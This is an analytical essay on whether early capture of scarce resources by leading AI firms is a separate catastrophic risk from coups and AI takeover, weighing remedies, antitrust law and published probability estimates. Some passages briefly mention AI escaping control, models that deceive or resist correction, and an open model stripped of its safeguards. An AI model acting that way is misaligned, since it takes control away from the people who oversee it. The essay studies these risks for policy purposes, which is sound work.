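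Fear of losing control of AI can also increase the risk that power becomes concentrated. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, worries both that AI could escape human control and that people frightened of this will give up too much liberty for safety. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advises readers to take Anthropic's safety warnings seriously, but not to accept them as cover for entrenching American laboratories. Altman competes with Anthropic and has a commercial interest in this debate, but he may still be right.

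### Why it might be a separate risk

The main argument for treating power concentration as a distinct risk is that it could happen even if every AI did exactly what its operator wanted. *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) presents this as a tree of questions. If people build superintelligence and fail to align it, the result is either extinction or life alongside machines that mostly leave people alone. If it reliably follows its operators' intentions, the outcome depends on how many such systems there are. One system leads to a world state, a few lead to power concentration, and many lead to a standoff.

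The argument holds only if "perfectly aligned" means that an AI follows its operator's intentions. Borretti distinguishes this from an AI that follows an impersonal set of values. An obedient AI would help its owner corner a resource, while an AI with good values of its own might refuse. Solving alignment in the second sense could prevent the harm, but it would also leave an AI deciding which human plans may go ahead, a branch that leads to a singleton on Borretti's tree.

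Another argument for treating this risk as distinct from misalignment is that people would be responsible for the harm. Developers test for misaligned AI by checking whether a model deceives them or resists correction. A model that faithfully helped its owner buy up the world's best power sites would pass those tests. Evidence of the owner's plan would be in contracts, land registries and company accounts. People can also be voted out, sued or arrested, at least until they control the institutions that hold them accountable.

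The remedies also differ, though they overlap. Hadshar proposes every remedy in this table except limits on exclusive supply contracts, which follow from Salop's analysis of how a dominant firm can shut out an entrant.

| Remedy | AI takeover | Coup by people using AI | Early capture of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit models for hidden goals and loyalties | Helps | Helps | Little effect |
| Train AI to follow the law | Helps if the training works | Helps | Helps only if the capture is illegal |
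| Give legislators and auditors the best models | Helps them detect problems | Helps | Helps them see what is becoming scarce |
| Build data centres in several democracies | Little effect | Helps | Helps directly |
| Limit exclusive supply contracts | Little effect | Little effect | Helps directly |

Hadshar stresses the overlap because work on one risk often reduces another. An audit, for example, can reveal tampering by a person or an AI. But audits do almost nothing about the ownership of mines and grid connections. That is a practical reason to give resources separate attention, even if control of them turns out to be only part of a larger risk.

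### Would antitrust law be enough?

Competition authorities already act against firms that use exclusive deals to shut out rivals, as they did against the pipe-fitting company McWane over its deals with distributors. If early control of resources is just monopoly, these authorities could handle it, and it would not need its own category of catastrophic risk.

Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but not sufficient. Authorities usually examine one market at a time. Customers may be able to choose among several AI models that all depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier, so each market could look competitive even if that supplier had great power over all of them. Outside experts may struggle to expose this because few universities can afford the compute to study frontier models, and many rely on cloud credits from the companies they would need to investigate.

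Large buyers can also make a resource scarce without breaking competition law. In London, housing developments have faced delays in areas where data centres compete with them for electricity. Ireland's energy regulator adopted a new policy on connecting data centres because their electricity demand was growing so fast.

These examples also support the view that this is not a distinct catastrophic risk, because ordinary regulators responded. Ohio introduced special electricity tariffs to make data centres bear more of the financial risk of the infrastructure built for them. Utility regulation, planning law and antitrust together might therefore prevent a company from cornering the electricity supply without anyone having to treat it as an existential risk.

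A competition authority can't break up its own government, let alone a foreign one, and governments hold several of the tightest chokepoints. Antitrust law also works only if the state is stronger than the firm and has time to act. A company whose factories doubled every month, as in Davidson's extreme case, could grow too powerful for a court's remedy to work before the court had ruled. The objection is largely right for a company growing at today's speed.

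### A step towards something else

Cornering a resource might be only a stage in a more familiar kind of catastrophe. The leader could use the money to fund a coup, or it could lose control of its AI, which would then control the mines and power stations. Forethought suggests that someone who wanted to take over the world might do best to stage a coup first in the United States, or in whichever country led in AI. They would then control a government before they controlled the resources.

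Hadshar's forum post *New 80k problem profile* mentions two complaints she has heard about the distinction between human and AI takeover. One is that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so observers at the time might find it hard to tell which was in charge. The other is that the distinction might not matter much, because the future would have lost most of its value either way.

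This is a good reason not to count the same disaster twice. If *A* is a coup and *B* is early capture of resources, the chance that at least one happens is

*P*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A* and *B*)

Suppose a coup has a 10% chance and resource capture a 6% chance, and half of the resource capture cases also involve a coup. The chance of at least one is then 10 + 6 − 3 = 13%, so resource capture adds only three percentage points to a forecast that already includes coups.

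Those remaining cases are at least conceivable. Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a future in which elections continue but decide very little. In it, voters choose whichever candidate promises them the most material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Such a group could hold power because it owns compute and energy, without ever giving an illegal order.

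Power could also become concentrated without anyone plotting to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. As AI becomes cheaper than human workers and better at making decisions, organisations that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care about its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to change laws and public opinion in their favour, which would make them richer still.

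von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, makes a related point about democracy, which is historically unusual and depends on conditions that automation could remove. Early capture of resources differs from this kind of slow decline because somebody has to act, and to act before others do. It also gives regulators something specific to prevent. A ban on exclusive deals might stop a leader from cornering chips, but it wouldn't give ordinary workers back their bargaining power.

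### How often would resources be the main route?

Researchers concerned about concentrated power mostly worry about routes other than early control of resources. Hadshar's profile groups the causes into power grabs, economic forces and interference with people's ability to understand events. Early control of space resources is one of three economic mechanisms she lists, alongside outgrowing the rest of the world and making voters economically irrelevant. She adds that there may be no first-mover advantage in space. According to *New 80k problem profile*, researchers disagree about which route and which actors to fear most, so her list doesn't represent a consensus. MacAskill and Moorhouse also list early capture of resources as one of several ways to concentrate power in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

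Supporters could reply that resources matter in nearly every route to power. A coup plotter needs compute to run an AI workforce, and a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world needs energy and chips. But resources can be useful to anyone seeking power, as money is, without early acquisition deciding the outcome. A coup might succeed with rented data centres if the plotters kept control of them for a few days.

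Hadshar's three groups of causes also strengthen one another, and control of a resource could connect them. A company that owned scarce power sites could grow rich, use the money to influence politicians, and then win rules that kept its rivals out. Early capture would contribute to that outcome but would not be the main cause. On this evidence, early capture is better described as one mechanism of power concentration than as a separate catastrophic risk.

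### The danger of spreading AI more widely

Giving more people access to advanced AI, the obvious remedy for concentration, could make other risks worse. Borretti describes how a terrorist might use an openly available model after someone had removed its safeguards. An official laboratory could also cause a pandemic by accident if AI helped it run many more experiments on dangerous viruses. Having more developers could speed up the race, since each would fear falling behind.

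Open-weight models make it harder for any one company to control access to AI, but they cannot be withdrawn if they prove dangerous. Wheatley reports that Anthropic refused to endorse such models in July 2026, while Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta argued that American developers should release them to avoid losing customers to Chinese companies.

Hadshar proposes sharing the best capabilities widely when this is safe and otherwise giving them only to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. That would let others check the leader without giving everyone dangerous capabilities, but it depends on those bodies being trustworthy. She warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power.

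Spreading resources is safer in one way than spreading models, because owning a power site doesn't teach a company how to build a biological weapon. But distributing chips and electricity more widely would still allow more developers to compete, which could intensify the race. An authority that spreads ownership could reduce this problem by requiring every large user of compute to meet the same safety rules.

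Public warnings that early control could become permanent might prompt people to rush to take control first, or teach them methods they hadn't considered. Hadshar therefore prefers measures that plotters would find hard to exploit, such as transparency rules, to detailed descriptions of how to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of things to buy before others notice their value illustrates the problem, since readers could use it as either a warning or a plan.

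### Two estimates and what they count

The most specific estimate comes from Forethought's newsletter in November 2026. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives about a 23% probability that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and the alignment problem is solved.

The 23% figure combines direct guesses with a simple model that takes more detailed guesses as its inputs. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistencies, but the inputs are still guesses, and nonplus gives wide ranges. The figure also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who gave the first an 80% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first happened, would get 0.8 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 9%. That leaves out any concentration of power in futures where one of the assumptions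 fails.

Heads of government play a part in more than half of the 23%. The most likely routes are that an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or that a democracy's elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because, as in the objection to premise 3, the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

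*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a broader estimate from 272 experts. They gave "power centralization" an 18% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, and an 11% chance if they took practical, cost-effective measures. The estimate for misalignment fell more, from about 17% to 9%, so the experts may have thought concentrated power was harder to prevent.

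The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. When everyone could choose from the full list, 23.5% put power centralisation among their top three concerns, the second-highest share after weapons and cyberattacks.

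| | nonplus | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Concentrated power or unfairly shared benefits cause catastrophic harm |
| Timing | Superintelligence arrives this century | 2025 to 2030 |
| Main assumption | Alignment is solved | No extra measures against AI risks |
| Method | One person's guesses and a simple model | Average of many experts' judgements |
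| Estimate | About 23% | 18%, or 11% with practical measures |

The experts set the threshold for catastrophe far below permanent domination. It covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. Monopolists who overcharged the world by $20 billion a year would cause $100 billion in losses in five years. The researchers acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might belong with harms such as 100 million deaths, and that a single scale makes such different outcomes hard to compare.

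The experts were also specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts. Earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Disagreement was greater for risks with no historical frequency to learn from, including power centralisation. The estimate of an 18% chance within five years is therefore a better measure of how worried these experts were than of how likely such a catastrophe is.

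Neither estimate measures early capture of resources. The experts rated a category defined as a concentration of "power and resources" among people with access to powerful AI. "Resources" there covers wealth in general, and the definition doesn't require anyone to gain control of a scarce input, though some experts mentioned first-mover advantages as a cause of the most severe risks. The 23% forecast is about who ends up in control, by any means. If early capture of resources were decisive in, purely for illustration, a tenth of those cases, it would account for about 2 of the 23 percentage points.

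### How official and company frameworks class the risk

The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies concentrated power most clearly. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 smaller categories, which the Delphi researchers later used. "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" is a category in the socioeconomic and environmental domain, while misuse by malicious people and failures of AI systems belong to other domains. The repository puts each risk in the single category that fits best, but a scenario in which a company corners the market in chips, stages a coup and then loses control of its AI could fit in all three domains.

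Official reports give the subject less space. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its chapters on systemic risks cover the labour market and human autonomy. The 2025 edition had a section on market concentration, but it dealt mainly with the risk that a fault in one widely used model could disrupt many industries at once. Relying on one supplier creates that risk even if the supplier does not want to dominate anyone.

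The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Concentration of power appears only among the examples of other risks to consider.

The leading companies' safety frameworks have mostly followed the same pattern.

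| Document | Main dangers it tracks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 versions) | Weapons and automated AI research |

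None of these versions has a category for a company that uses its lead to gain lasting power. One reason is that the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, and testing a model can't show who has bought mining rights. Another is that a company would be judging its own ambitions. Thresholds for automated research cover the most likely source of a large lead, but the companies respond to them mainly with security and safety measures, not with limits on what they may own.

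Documents that govern how models behave address the problem more directly. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 forbids the model to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. Tyrants have always needed many people to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as a soldier or an official might. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude is to consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable and whether the action is open or secret.

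OpenAI took a more general approach in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, the company said that humanity should control how AI is used and promised not to let its models erode participation in civic life. Its 2018 charter had already committed it to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

These rules target illegitimate power, but the leader in MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario could do a great deal legitimately. Anthropic's constitution accepts that people seek advantage in many lawful ways in ordinary economic life. A model that followed it would probably refuse to help plan a coup, but it might still help its owner find an undervalued mineral, draft an exclusive contract for a power site and file patents, because each request would look like normal business.
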